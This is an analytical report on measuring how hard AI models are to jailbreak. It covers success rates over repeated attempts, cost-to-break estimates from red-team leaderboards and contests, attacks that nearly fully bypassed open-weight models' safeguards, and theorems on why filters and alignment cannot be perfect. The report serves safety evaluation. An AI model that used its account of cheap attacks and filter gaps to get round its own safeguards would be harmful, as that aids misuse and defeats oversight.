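
A success rate of 0.3% sounds reassuring, but an attacker can try again. If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one success is therefore

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.3%, the formula gives 26% after 100 attempts and 95% after 1,000. The table applies it to the lowest, average and highest rates from the November challenge.

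| Attempts | p = 0.3% | p = 2.8% | p = 11.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 2.8% | 11.4% |
| 10 | 3% | 25% | 70% |
| 100 | 26% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An attacker who can make 1,000 attempts would probably break all three models, so the last row hardly distinguishes between them. A lower success rate does force the attacker to search longer. The attacker has a 50% chance of success after about 6 attempts at a rate of 11.4%, and after about 231 at 0.3%. Whether 231 attempts are a serious obstacle depends on how much effort each one takes and on what else the developer does. A program might send 231 messages in minutes, but a person whose account gets banned after ten suspicious messages would need 24 accounts.

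Compounding also explains the steep rise in the 2025 replay. If each attempt had a 20% chance of success, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 89% of the time, which is close to what the organisers saw. A defence that stops most single attempts can still fail within ten, so a success rate means very little without the number of attempts.

Very low success rates are hard to measure because automated judges make mistakes. The organisers of the 2025 contest found that some submissions satisfied the judges without doing what the task required. Suppose a model's true rate is 0.1% and the judge wrongly accepts 0.2% of the failed attempts. The measured rate is then about 0.3%, and two of every three recorded breaks are mistakes. The same judge would barely change the measured rate for a model with a true rate of 10%. As models improve, judging errors make up a larger share of the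 recorded breaks, and the measured rate can stop falling even though the true rate continues to fall.

### Why the formula fails for a mixed set of requests

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but in practice the chance depends on the request. A model might answer a mildly worrying chemistry question after a few attempts, but refuse thousands of attempts to get it to explain the synthesis of a nerve agent.

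In an extreme case, half the requests have a 0.6% chance of success per attempt and the other half can never succeed. The average is still 0.3%. After 1,000 attempts on each request, the attacker has broken almost all of the first half and none of the second, or about 50% overall. Applying the formula to the average would predict 95%.

In practice, difficulty varies more smoothly across requests. Let U(k) be the share of requests that remain unbroken after k attempts on each. If each attempt breaks a given request with probability p, the request survives all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, which is close to e^(−pk) when p is small. This is exponential decay, so each further attempt reduces the survival probability by the same fraction. U(k) is the average of these curves over all requests. Attackers tend to break the easy requests first, so the remaining ones are harder on average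 and progress slows.

How much it slows depends on how many requests have a chance very close to zero. If the number of such requests follows a suitable pattern, the average of all the exponential curves becomes a power law,

U(k) ≈ A / k^b,

where A and b are constants. Under a power law, multiplying the number of attempts by ten always divides the unbroken share by the same number, 10^b. A heavier tail of hard requests gives a smaller b and a slower decline.

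The next table compares two invented sets of requests with the same average chance of 0.3%. In the first set, every request is equally hard. In the second, the chances follow a gamma distribution, and about a quarter of the requests have less than a tenth of the average chance. For this set, U(k) = 1/√(1 + 0.006k), which gives b = 0.5.

| Attempts per request | Broken, if all are equally hard | Broken, if difficulty varies |
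|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 26% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 62% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 87% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 96% |

The two sets are indistinguishable after one attempt and still similar after 100. But breaking 95% of the requests takes about 1,000 attempts per request in the first set and about 66,500 in the second.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) gives this explanation of the power law. Earlier researchers had let models attempt mathematics problems many times, and had attacked models repeatedly with the same harmful requests. In both cases, the negative logarithm of the average success rate followed a power law. This quantity is nearly the same as the unbroken share once that share is small. The power law was puzzling because simple probability predicts exponential decay.

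Schaeffer and colleagues found that each problem, taken individually, did follow an exponential curve. The power law appeared only in the average, and only in sets where enough problems had a tiny chance of success. They also showed that a tester can predict b from the spread of single-attempt chances, using between 100 and 10,000 times less computation than making all the repeated attempts.

An average success rate can miss progress on the most dangerous requests because easier requests dominate it. Suppose nine requests each have a 3% chance of succeeding per attempt, and a tenth, the only truly dangerous one, has a 1% chance. The average is 2.8%. If a new classifier makes the dangerous request a thousand times harder to break and leaves the other nine unchanged, the average falls only to 2.7%, although the developer has solved most of the problem that matters. A nearly flat average like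 Gray Swan's, at around 3% in both contests, is therefore equally compatible with large gains on a few subjects and with no gains at all.

Attackers differ as much as requests do. In Gray Swan's November totals, only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke anything, and those who did averaged 133 breaks each. If the 5.7 million attempts had been spread evenly, at about 1,260 per person, and each had a 2.8% chance of success, practically everyone would have succeeded at least once. Most of the unsuccessful participants may have given up after a few messages, or they may have had much less skill. Either way, the 2.8% overall success rate describes neither the typical participant nor the expert that a developer should worry about.

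One person's attempts are also not independent of each other. A skilled attacker learns from each refusal, so the hundredth attempt may have better odds than the first, and adaptive testing is designed to measure this. An attacker who repeats a failed idea gains much less than the formula predicts. The 95% figure for 1,000 attempts could therefore be too high or too low, depending on who is attacking and what they want.

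### From a small test to millions of requests

A developer might test a few thousand harmful requests before releasing a model, but users might then send millions, and the worst of those will probably be worse than any in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate how much worse.

They start from each request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model produces the harmful behaviour when someone sends that request. This can be far too small to detect by sampling. But if the behaviour is a specific answer, a developer can calculate its probability from those the model assigns to each successive piece of text. A request that has never produced the answer might have a one in 100 million chance of doing so.

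Next, Jones and colleagues look only at the highest probabilities, using extreme-value theory, which engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of river levels. They convert each probability p into a score, s = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. For a wide range of distributions, when s is high, the share of requests scoring above s shrinks roughly exponentially as s increases. A graph of the logarithm of that share against s is therefore close to a straight line at the highest scores.

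The forecast extends this line. To estimate the worst of a million requests, a tester fits the line to the highest scores in the small test, finds the score that only one request in a million would exceed, and converts it back into a probability. In terms of p, a straight line means that the worst probability among n requests, pₙ, follows

−ln pₙ = B / n^d,

where the test results determine the constants B and d.

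Suppose that the worst of 1,000 tested requests has a 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸) chance of working. A tester who sent each request once would almost certainly record a success rate of zero. But if d is about 0.3, each tenfold increase in n halves the exponent, so the worst of 10,000 requests would have a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance of working, the worst of 100,000 a 1 in 100 chance, and the worst of a million a 1 in 10 chance.

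In experiments by Jones and colleagues, forecasts of this kind anticipated several kinds of bad behaviour, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis, at up to 1,000 times as many requests as the test had used. This makes them much more informative than a success rate of zero, which doesn't show whether failures are slightly too rare for the test to catch or extremely rare, so two models that both score zero could have very different values of d.

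The forecast assumes that later requests resemble the tested ones, which may be roughly true of ordinary users. But attackers drop what fails and copy what works, so their requests drift towards the dangerous end of the tested distribution, and a new kind of attack may fall outside it entirely. The forecast is therefore probably too optimistic when attackers are determined. It also assumes a fixed model, so the line has to be refitted each time the developer changes the safeguards.

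### What spoils a comparison between years

If attackers succeed on 1.4% of attempts in Gray Swan's next contest, half the November 2026 rate, several changes other than better models could explain the drop.

Most obviously, the success rate can change because the mix of attacks changes. In the 2025 contest, indirect attacks succeeded nearly five times as often as direct ones, and the figures imply that about a third of the sessions were indirect. With the same models, a contest of only indirect attacks would have had a success rate of 27.1% instead of 12.7%. The $300,000 competition that Gray Swan launched in October 2026 consists only of indirect prompt injection, so a trend line from the 2025 average through its results would appear to show safeguards getting much worse.

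Results also depend on the length of the conversation. Conley and Chang (2026), in *proprietary problems*, tested 15 closed models for Cisco with 30,090 single messages and 6,986 attacks that continued over several turns. The two tests ranked the models in different orders and exposed different failures. Cisco sells AI security products and has an interest in finding gaps, but the design is sound because both tests covered the same models. A company that trained mainly against single messages could rise in the single-message ranking without improving its position in the other.

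Static attacks avoid this problem, but developers soon become familiar with them. Gray Swan tries to keep its tests fresh by drawing attacks from new competitions. Fresh attacks test the current model better but make its score harder to compare with last year's.

The standard for success can also change. In one earlier challenge, Gray Swan required an attack to work in all of several test cases, and about 7% of submissions passed. An attack that works 59% of the time in a single case would pass five independent cases only 7% of the time, so the success rate could be 59% or 7% depending on the rule. The stricter rule is closer to what a criminal needs from a reusable jailbreak, but its results aren't comparable with rates that count single successes.

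Prizes affect which models people attack and how hard they try. In another early contest, with $40,000 in total prizes, Gray Swan split $3,000 per model among everyone who broke it. That came to $1.74 for each of one model's 1,723 breaks and $2.29 for each of another's 1,312. Payments like these reward people for repeating a method that works and give them little reason to spend a week on the hardest target. A large prize for the first break of each model would probably draw more failed attempts against the strongest models and so lower their measured attack success rates, even though people were trying harder to break them.

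The number of participants also differs, from almost 2,000 in the 2025 contest to 4,508 in the later totals. Yet Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The star of the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. When Gray Swan relaunched the Arena in October 2026, it added beginner-friendly challenges and training certificates.

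A larger share of beginners lowers the average success rate, even if experts succeed as often as before. If experts succeed in 5% of attempts and beginners in 0.5%, the overall rate is 2.75% when each group makes half the attempts. If beginners make four-fifths of the attempts, the rate drops to 1.4%, about half. A fair comparison would follow the same experts from one contest to the next, though they would have gained experience in between.

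Even within one contest, a model can look weaker because it was added late. The organisers in 2025 added OpenAI's o3 after participants had spent weeks perfecting their attacks on other models, and warned that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on o3.

FAR.AI's leaderboard avoids several of these problems by testing four models under identical conditions (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). This allows a fair comparison between companies on one date, but not between dates.

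Changes in the safeguards themselves are the hardest to detect. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that tests closed models through their makers' services but runs open-weight models without safety classifiers. This is sensible because a criminal can remove the classifiers from a downloaded model. But if a developer releases the weights of one model and not the next, the score could jump without any change in how the model was trained. The index also deducts points for over-refusal, which a raw attack success rate doesn't measure.

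The same model can refuse harmful requests far more often with some safeguards than with others. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of one underlying model with several sets of safeguards. With OpenAI's separate classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening, and it refused them less often than earlier models in the series, including GPT-6 Astra, had in the same condition. With the full production safeguards, every version refused the task throughout the tests.

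Depending on the configuration, then, a tester could have correctly reported either that GPT-6.2 Astra was a serious step backwards or that it was perfectly secure on this task. The production result shows what a member of the public would face, while the result without classifiers shows how much the product relied on them. After SecureBio reported the weakness, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without classifiers. An outsider who compared only the finished products would have seen no difference between the generations.

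Companies also adjust their safeguards after release. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of how models handle biology requests. Scores on the test change from one day to the next, which SecureBio takes as evidence that developers keep modifying the systems around their models. A success rate, like a time to break, therefore applies to one version of the safeguards, and two laboratories that run the same test a week apart may be testing different versions.

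## What does it cost to break a model?

An attack success rate doesn't measure how much effort each attempt took, though one attempt may use a ready-made message and another may take hours of computation.

Security engineers have long rated systems by their work factor, the amount of computation an attacker needs to break them. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) propose rating language models the same way, because real attackers have limited budgets and prefer attacks that pay off. They argue that developers should aim for what this report calls a high plateau, where attacks are too expensive for realistic attackers, rather than closure, where attacks are impossible.

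The formula C = c/p, where c is the cost of testing one candidate and p is the share that work, follows from a short argument. Let N be the average number of candidates an attacker tests before one works. The attacker always tests the first. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the attacker is back at the start with an average of N still to go. Therefore

N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p,

and at c dollars per candidate the average cost is c/p. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on attacks that unfold over several turns, uses the same ratio for single harmful requests, dividing the average effort per request by the success rate. It then divides the result by the cost of breaking the undefended model. That second step is useful for comparing years. If computation becomes cheaper, both costs fall together, and the ratio still shows how much the defence adds.

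### How FAR.AI priced four models

The most direct attempt to measure C is FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard of July 2026. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly from public sources, that can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer composed another 500 by hand. The goal was to get answers to 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the requests asked for technical details with little legitimate use, and the other half openly stated a harmful aim.

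Running every attack on every request against four models would have taken 2.16 million tests, so the team filtered the attacks in three stages. It first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and kept those that succeeded on at least half. It then tried those on 24 new requests, with the same threshold. Finally, it ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in the domain and counted any that succeeded on at least 75% as universal jailbreaks. An attack that works on 75% of requests has a 97% chance of passing the first stage, compared with 11% for one that works on 25%, so the filter saves a lot of money while losing few good attacks.

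| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost per universal jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Each dollar figure is the total spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The figures imply that the random search cost about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini, or roughly $3.70 and $5 per candidate. Gemini cost more per jailbreak mainly because fewer candidates worked, and only partly because each one cost more to test.

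An expert would need to test only 1.3 candidates on average to break Grok and 2.2 to break Gemini. Most of the cost would then be the expert's time, for which the leaderboard gives no price.

FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, says $58 is enough to get harmful information from Grok in every domain. That is too strong, because the search found no universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 in biology. The post also prices Grok at $24 in cyber, its cheapest domain. A domain's figure can be lower than the overall $58 because an attack that works in four domains counts only once toward the overall figure but once toward each of the four domain figures.

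### What the automated graders missed

There were hundreds of thousands of answers, too many to read by hand, so three automated graders judged whether each answer complied, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful material. An answer had to satisfy all three to count as a successful attack. To check the graders, FAR.AI's red-teamers labelled 600 answers. The graders wrongly passed 2.3% of the unsuccessful attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

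At these error rates, an attack that works on 75% of requests would score only about 58%, and an attack would have to work on about 98% to reach the 75% threshold. The true number of universal jailbreaks of Grok and Gemini is therefore probably higher than the table shows, and the true cost is probably lower.

Biology is the most doubtful case, because the graders missed a third of the successful answers there. At that rate, even an attack that worked every time would score 67% and not count as universal. The miss rate must have been lower for some attacks, since ten expert attacks on the older Grok 4.3 did count as universal in biology. Grok 4.5 and Gemini also blocked over 80% of direct biology requests before the model began to answer, which suggests a real defence. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence than finding none in cyber would be, because the graders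 missed only 11% of successful answers in cyber.

Grading errors are less likely to explain the clean results of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The human labellers checked a random sample of 200 answers from two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and confirmed no successful attacks that the graders had missed.

### Where the $14,000 bound comes from

When no candidate works, c/p can't give an estimate, but it can give a lower bound. As with fruitless hours of searching, the chance of n failures in a row is about e^(−pn), which drops to 5% when pn is about 3. A tester who sees n failures can therefore be 95% confident that p is below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Putting this into the cost formula gives

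C > cn/3.

Since cn is the total cost of the search, a failed search supports a lower bound of about a third of that amount. If the $5,000 search on Gemini had found nothing, the bound would have been about $1,700.

Timm and colleagues use a more detailed formula for an attacker who needs only one universal jailbreak. This attacker screens each candidate on eight requests and drops it unless at least half succeed. Survivors face up to 103 requests in total, enough to be fairly sure that the jailbreak is reliable. The expected cost is

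C = a × [8 + 95s] × (n/W) × R.

Here a is the price of one request, s is the share of candidates that pass the screen, and W is the expected number of the n candidates that pass both steps. R is 1 if the successful attacks are all different and rises if they are variations on one idea. By this measure, breaking Grok in cyber costs $206, compared with the $24 in the launch post, because the attacker also pays to confirm the jailbreak and repeats of the same idea don't count as extra successes.

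If nothing works, W is zero and the cost is infinite, so the appendix replaces W with 3, following the rule of three. This gives a bound of $14,200 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in each domain, and for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology.

The appendix gives the same $14,200 bound for an attacker who screens candidates and for one who skips the screen and runs all 103 requests on every candidate. But the two bounds should differ, because when almost nothing passes the screen, the bracket in the formula is about 8 for the first attacker and 103 for the second. If $14,200 is right for the attacker who doesn't screen, the bound for the one who does should be closer to $1,100. That is still above all the finite estimates for Grok and Gemini, which run from $102 to $581, so the ranking doesn't change. But the gap between the best and worst defended models may be smaller than the "more than a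 hundredfold" stated in the launch post.

### A bound on static attacks only

Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because running them for every request would have cost too much. They note that these attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where static attacks stop making progress.

This limits what the bound can show. A free attacker uses the cheapest method available, so C is the lowest cost across all methods, and a high cost for one method doesn't show that C is high. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 either, with random or expert attacks, yet the UK AI Security Institute's experts had broken it in six hours in April. At $150 an hour, those six hours cost $900. The two results don't contradict each other, because OpenAI changed the safeguards in between and the Institute may have had help that outsiders lack. But taking $14,200 as the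 price of breaking GPT-5.5 could overstate it by a factor of more than ten.

For the same reason, the leaderboard can't show whether the leading companies are improving. The test found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or their successors, so C could have doubled or halved between generations without changing the result. The test is more informative about xAI. Grok 4.5 no longer had the biology jailbreaks found in Grok 4.3, but it had about as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more, in each of the other four domains.

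The leaderboard also doesn't adjust for over-refusal, so some of Fable 5's advantage may come from its wide safety margin.

### Counting computation instead of dollars

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure an attack by the number of arithmetic operations it needs rather than by its price, because AI companies change their prices for reasons unrelated to security. Running a model takes about 2NL operations, where N is the number of parameters and L is the length of the text in tokens (pieces of words). A model with 8 billion parameters therefore uses about 4 trillion operations to produce 250 tokens. The count also includes the operations of any other model that helps write the attack or judge the answers.

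The study tested three kinds of attack on ten small open-weight models, allowing ten queries per harmful request. One kind uses ready-made templates, another has a second model rewrite the request, and the third uses the target model's parameters to guide a search. For each attack, the study plots the share of requests that succeed against the computation used, and summarises the curve by the computation needed to reach 50%.

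Four of the models were successive training stages of Tulu 3, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. The table shows the average computation, in trillions of operations, that each attack needed to succeed on half the requests.

| Training stage | Templates | Rewriting | Parameter-based search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training as an assistant | 9.2 | 11.2 | 59.3 |
| After imitating good answers | 52.4 | Not reached | Not reached |
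| After learning from preferences | 40.9 | 79.9 | 521.2 |
| After rewards for correct answers | 25.7 | 72.4 | 503.6 |

The first stage of training greatly raised the cost of every attack, but the next two reversed part of the increase. In *TRACE*, template attacks after the first stage cost 5.7 times as much as they did against the undefended model, but only 2.8 times as much after the last stage. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained too few attacks, and that rewards for correct answers may have displaced careful refusals. A company that measured C after the first stage but released the model after the last would overstate the model's security.

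Those later stages were not mainly about safety, so a better test is a model trained specifically to be safer. In Qwen3-4B, such training raised the computation needed for the template attack from 21.2 to 24.5 trillion operations, and for the rewriting attack from 31.3 to 44.8 trillion. But the parameter-based search, which had never reached 50% on the original model, now reached it at 189 trillion. The training had used attacks written in ordinary language, and this search produces text that looks quite different. Even the rewriting attack worked better against the safer model when the attacker had little computation, so the training helped only against attackers with more.

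The gains also varied by subject. In the safety-trained model, a template attack cost about five times as much for harassment, the most expensive subject, as for cybercrime, the cheapest. A company could truthfully report a higher average cost while attacks seeking more dangerous content remained cheap.

Computation is also an imperfect measure of how hard a model is to break, because larger models take more of it to run. The parameter-based search needed 20 times as much computation on the largest Qwen2.5 model tested, with 7 billion parameters, as on the smallest, with 0.5 billion. Ehghaghi and colleagues take this as evidence that the larger model is more resistant. But it has about 14 times as many parameters, and each step of the search needs roughly that much more computation, so most of the increase reflects the model's size. The template attack needed only 2.8 times as much computation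 on the larger model.

Even the most compute-intensive successful attack in the table would take only about five seconds on a chip that performs 100 trillion operations a second. The models had no separate classifiers, and none of the attacks was designed to defeat a particular defence, so we can't use these figures to estimate the compute needed to break a leading model. But they are evidence against the idea that C rises automatically as developers add more training.

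### The attacker chooses the model

An attacker who can switch companies pays the lowest C among the models capable enough for the task. If all four models on the leaderboard were capable enough, the price in cyber would be Grok's $206. The attacker would still pay $206 if Anthropic made Fable 5 harder to break. Gray Swan's November tests showed gaps between companies in newer models too.

The relevant C depends on which models are capable enough for the task. Nearly any model can write a simple phishing email, so C is close to zero for that task, however hard the leading companies make their own models to break. For a task that only the strongest model can do, the relevant C is that model's own.

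FAR.AI proposes a Minimal Standard for Safeguards to raise the lowest C. To meet it, a model must withstand known and easily discoverable jailbreaks of the kinds on the leaderboard, in all five domains. Timm and colleagues chose a level that companies can reach with published defences that several competitors already use. They do not treat passing as proof of security, but failing shows that a model lags behind its peers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems.

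Meeting the standard requires engineering work, not a scientific breakthrough, but the best safeguards on the leaderboard came after more than a year of development. Because the standard covers only static attacks, a skilled person could still break a compliant model in an afternoon.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are usually the cheapest to break. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May. The model refused every harmful request they made directly, but three simple attacks succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain, including chemical and biological weapons. The attacks took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of an attacker's time, or $38, $113 and $375 at $150 an hour. The 15-minute attack was an unmodified public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model.

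The team used DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have added classifiers or blocked the public jailbreak. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

C shows little sign of rising. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, February 2025) found that people could easily remove the safeguards of DeepSeek-R1 and of closed models that customers could retrain, including GPT-4o. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026) reported that this newer Chinese model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly, but up to 99.4% under attack. For open-weight models, C appears to have stayed near zero throughout.

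Developers of open-weight models can still limit what an attacker gains from a jailbreak. Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, removed cyber-related data from the model's training while trying to keep its general coding skills. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report, the company does not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A model that never learned a skill can comply with a request but give little help. However, repairing and attacking software require overlapping skills, so removing only one ability is hard. Anyone with the weights and suitable data could also try to teach the model the missing skill.

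### Does a strong safeguard buy time?

The main argument for spending heavily to protect the leading models is that delaying attackers is valuable, even if they will eventually get the same capability from an open-weight model. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", according to the Cognitive Revolution podcast page *Helen Toner*. Society can use that time to prepare, for example by fixing vulnerable software before many attackers have a tool that finds the flaws.

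In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner presents this as a more realistic and less authoritarian alternative to trying to keep dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands permanently. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) make a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They argue that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as more companies develop advanced models, and that it also blocks beneficial uses, so they want societies to work on reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread.

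Suppose a leading company develops a model with a new cyber capability in January, and the model costs $300,000 to break. A rival matches the capability in March, but its model costs $200 to break. An open-weight model catches up in September. Most criminals get the capability in March, so the leader's safeguards have delayed them by two months. If the rival's safeguards had been as strong as the leader's, the delay would have been eight months. The weakest closed model near the frontier can therefore matter more than the open-weight models behind it, which is a strong argument for a minimum safeguard standard even if it does nothing about open weights.

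Eight months help little if hospitals and water companies don't use them to fix their software. Strict safeguards can slow those fixes, since cyber classifiers also block some defenders. AI companies can reduce this problem by giving vetted defenders a version with looser safeguards, but each additional user might misuse the access or lose control of their account.

The delay also shortens if followers catch up faster, even if the leader's C stays the same. In the example, if the open-weight model was released in April instead of September, there would be at most three months to prepare, however much the leading company had spent on its safeguards.

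## Is there a proof that some jailbreak always exists?

If closure were possible, an AI company could hope to finish its safeguards and stop paying to keep C high. Since 2023, researchers have proved several theorems that seem to rule out closure. Each theorem is about a simplified mathematical version of a model or filter, so how much it implies about real products depends on its assumptions.

### Why a rare behaviour can still come out

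Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, study a model with no classifier around it. They treat it as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved, because models learn from both kinds of writing. Safety training makes the bad source's share of the mixture small but doesn't eliminate it. That share, before anyone types a prompt, is α.

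The theorem assumes that α is above zero and that the bad source behaves badly whatever text comes before. It also assumes that the two sources stay distinguishable, so that each sentence from the bad source gives, on average, at least β units of evidence about where it came from. Under these conditions, some prompt makes the whole model behave almost as badly as the bad source. A prompt of this many sentences is enough:

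n = [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4] / β.

Here ε is the gap that remains between the model and the bad source, on a scale of behaviour from −1 to +1.

The proof treats each sentence as evidence about which source the text comes from. Each sentence that is more typical of the bad source multiplies the odds of that source by about e^β. The odds start near α, so after n such sentences they are about α × e^(βn), which eventually exceeds any number, however small α was.

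Wolf and colleagues suggest, based on experiments with Meta's open-weight Llama models, that ln(1/α) could be between 18 and 30, and β between 5 and 20. If β = 5, ε = 0.1 and ln(1/α) = 18, which makes the bad source's share about one in 66 million, then n = (18 + 2.3 + 1.4)/5 ≈ 4.3, so five sentences are enough. If further training makes the bad source a thousand times rarer, n rises only to 5.7, so six sentences are enough.

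Several common defences force the attacker to write a longer prompt but don't make a jailbreak impossible. If the developer starts every conversation with a block of safety instructions, the attacker needs extra text in proportion to the block's length. In a longer conversation, the attacker also has to outweigh the model's own refusals, which count as evidence for the good source. Generating 1,000 answers and showing only the safest adds just ln(1,000)/β sentences to the prompt the attacker needs, or 1.4 in the example.

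Wolf and colleagues tested the prediction on Llama 2 13B Chat, which began behaving badly after roughly the predicted three sentences. They tested attitudes, such as agreeableness and views on immigration, so the result doesn't show that three sentences would get the model to help with a weapon. They also found that β was about five times larger after safety training than before. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out, which would partly cancel the benefit.

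The assumption that α is above zero is hard to reject, since language models give nearly every text some tiny probability. But the bad source must also be capable of the harm. A prompt could bring out harmful behavior but couldn't supply knowledge the model never learned. The theorem also leaves out separate classifiers and account bans, which can stop an answer the model would otherwise give.

### A prompt can exist and still cost too much to find

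According to the theorem, some five-sentence prompt works as a jailbreak, but it may be hard to find even though it is short. Five sentences come to roughly 100 tokens, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 texts of that length.

Wolf and colleagues prove that a jailbreak exists and also that most sufficiently long texts drawn from the bad source would work. An outsider has no direct access to that source in a commercial model, but an approximation was good enough on the open-weight model, so this obstacle may be small for some models.

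Even if a jailbreak always exists, C, the expected cost of finding one, could have almost any value. Suppose each trial costs one cent. If one candidate prompt in 100,000 works, C = c/p gives $1,000. If one in a trillion works, C is $10 billion. A working prompt exists in both cases, but a criminal would look for it only in the first.

Cryptographers already work with this distinction. Anyone can break an ordinary encrypted message by guessing the key, so a successful attack always exists, but the message is still safe if guessing would take longer than the age of the universe. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying this standard to AI. It defines security as a game against an attacker with stated powers and limited computation. In cryptography, a system counts as secure if every such attacker has a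 negligible advantage.

Nobody has shown that finding a jailbreak is as hard as guessing a cryptographic key. Cryptographers can often prove that breaking a system would require solving a well-studied mathematical problem, but no such problem is known for jailbreaks. Villa and colleagues add that nobody can define algorithmically what counts as a correct or useful answer from a general-purpose system, which makes such proofs harder to start. They suggest splitting the requirement into separate conditions and proving security for those.

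Until such proofs exist, C can only be measured. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that about 10,000 attempts were enough to get mid-sized open-weight models to comply with most of the harmful requests tested.

### Why no program can judge every output

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that a filter that judges the meaning of a model's output can't always be right, at least when the output is a computer program. The argument applies to developers who accept that their model will sometimes misbehave and rely on such a filter to catch the result.

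If a filter could always determine whether a program will ever do something harmful, we could also use it to determine whether any given harmless program ever finishes. We would attach a harmful step that runs only if the program finishes, then run the filter on the combination. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this second question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it for every program, so the perfect filter can't exist. Rice's theorem, which Glukhov and colleagues use, extends the result to practically every question about what programs do.

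In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) consider a model that can produce any finite text. They show that a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can always decide whether an output is forbidden. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases but not for a ban on programs that ever do harm, where every filter makes infinitely many mistakes. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar result for AI agents that run programs, and also shows that any finite blacklist of programs leaves out some dangerous ones.

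A filter can make infinitely many mistakes and still make them extremely rarely. It could use a list of every reply that users are at all likely to need, with the forbidden ones removed, and pass only replies on that list. Such a filter would let nothing forbidden through, and it would block a permitted reply only when somebody needed an unlisted one. Amer and colleagues use this argument to show that, for any given pattern of use, some filter of this kind brings over-refusal as close to zero as one likes. They have no general method for building it, but its existence means that undecidability sets no minimum on the average error. They also state that their theorem doesn't determine how likely or how costly an attack is.

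Real systems also limit the length of their outputs, so the number of possible outputs is finite. A table with the right verdict for each one would be a perfect filter. Undecidability therefore doesn't rule out a perfect filter for these systems, but the table would be too large for anyone to write.

Undecidability is also more relevant to some domains than others. Malware is a program, so the theorem applies to it fairly directly. Instructions for making a chemical weapon are meant for a person, and a filter doesn't have to predict the behaviour of arbitrary programs to recognise them. Amer and colleagues extend their result to people only by assuming a person who carries out every instruction exactly and has unlimited time and memory.

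Even for programs, prediction is sometimes unnecessary, because a monitor can watch a program run and stop it just before a forbidden action. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor can be perfect if it sees every action and can block each one. This could help a company control an agent on its own servers, but not if an attacker takes the finished code and runs it elsewhere.

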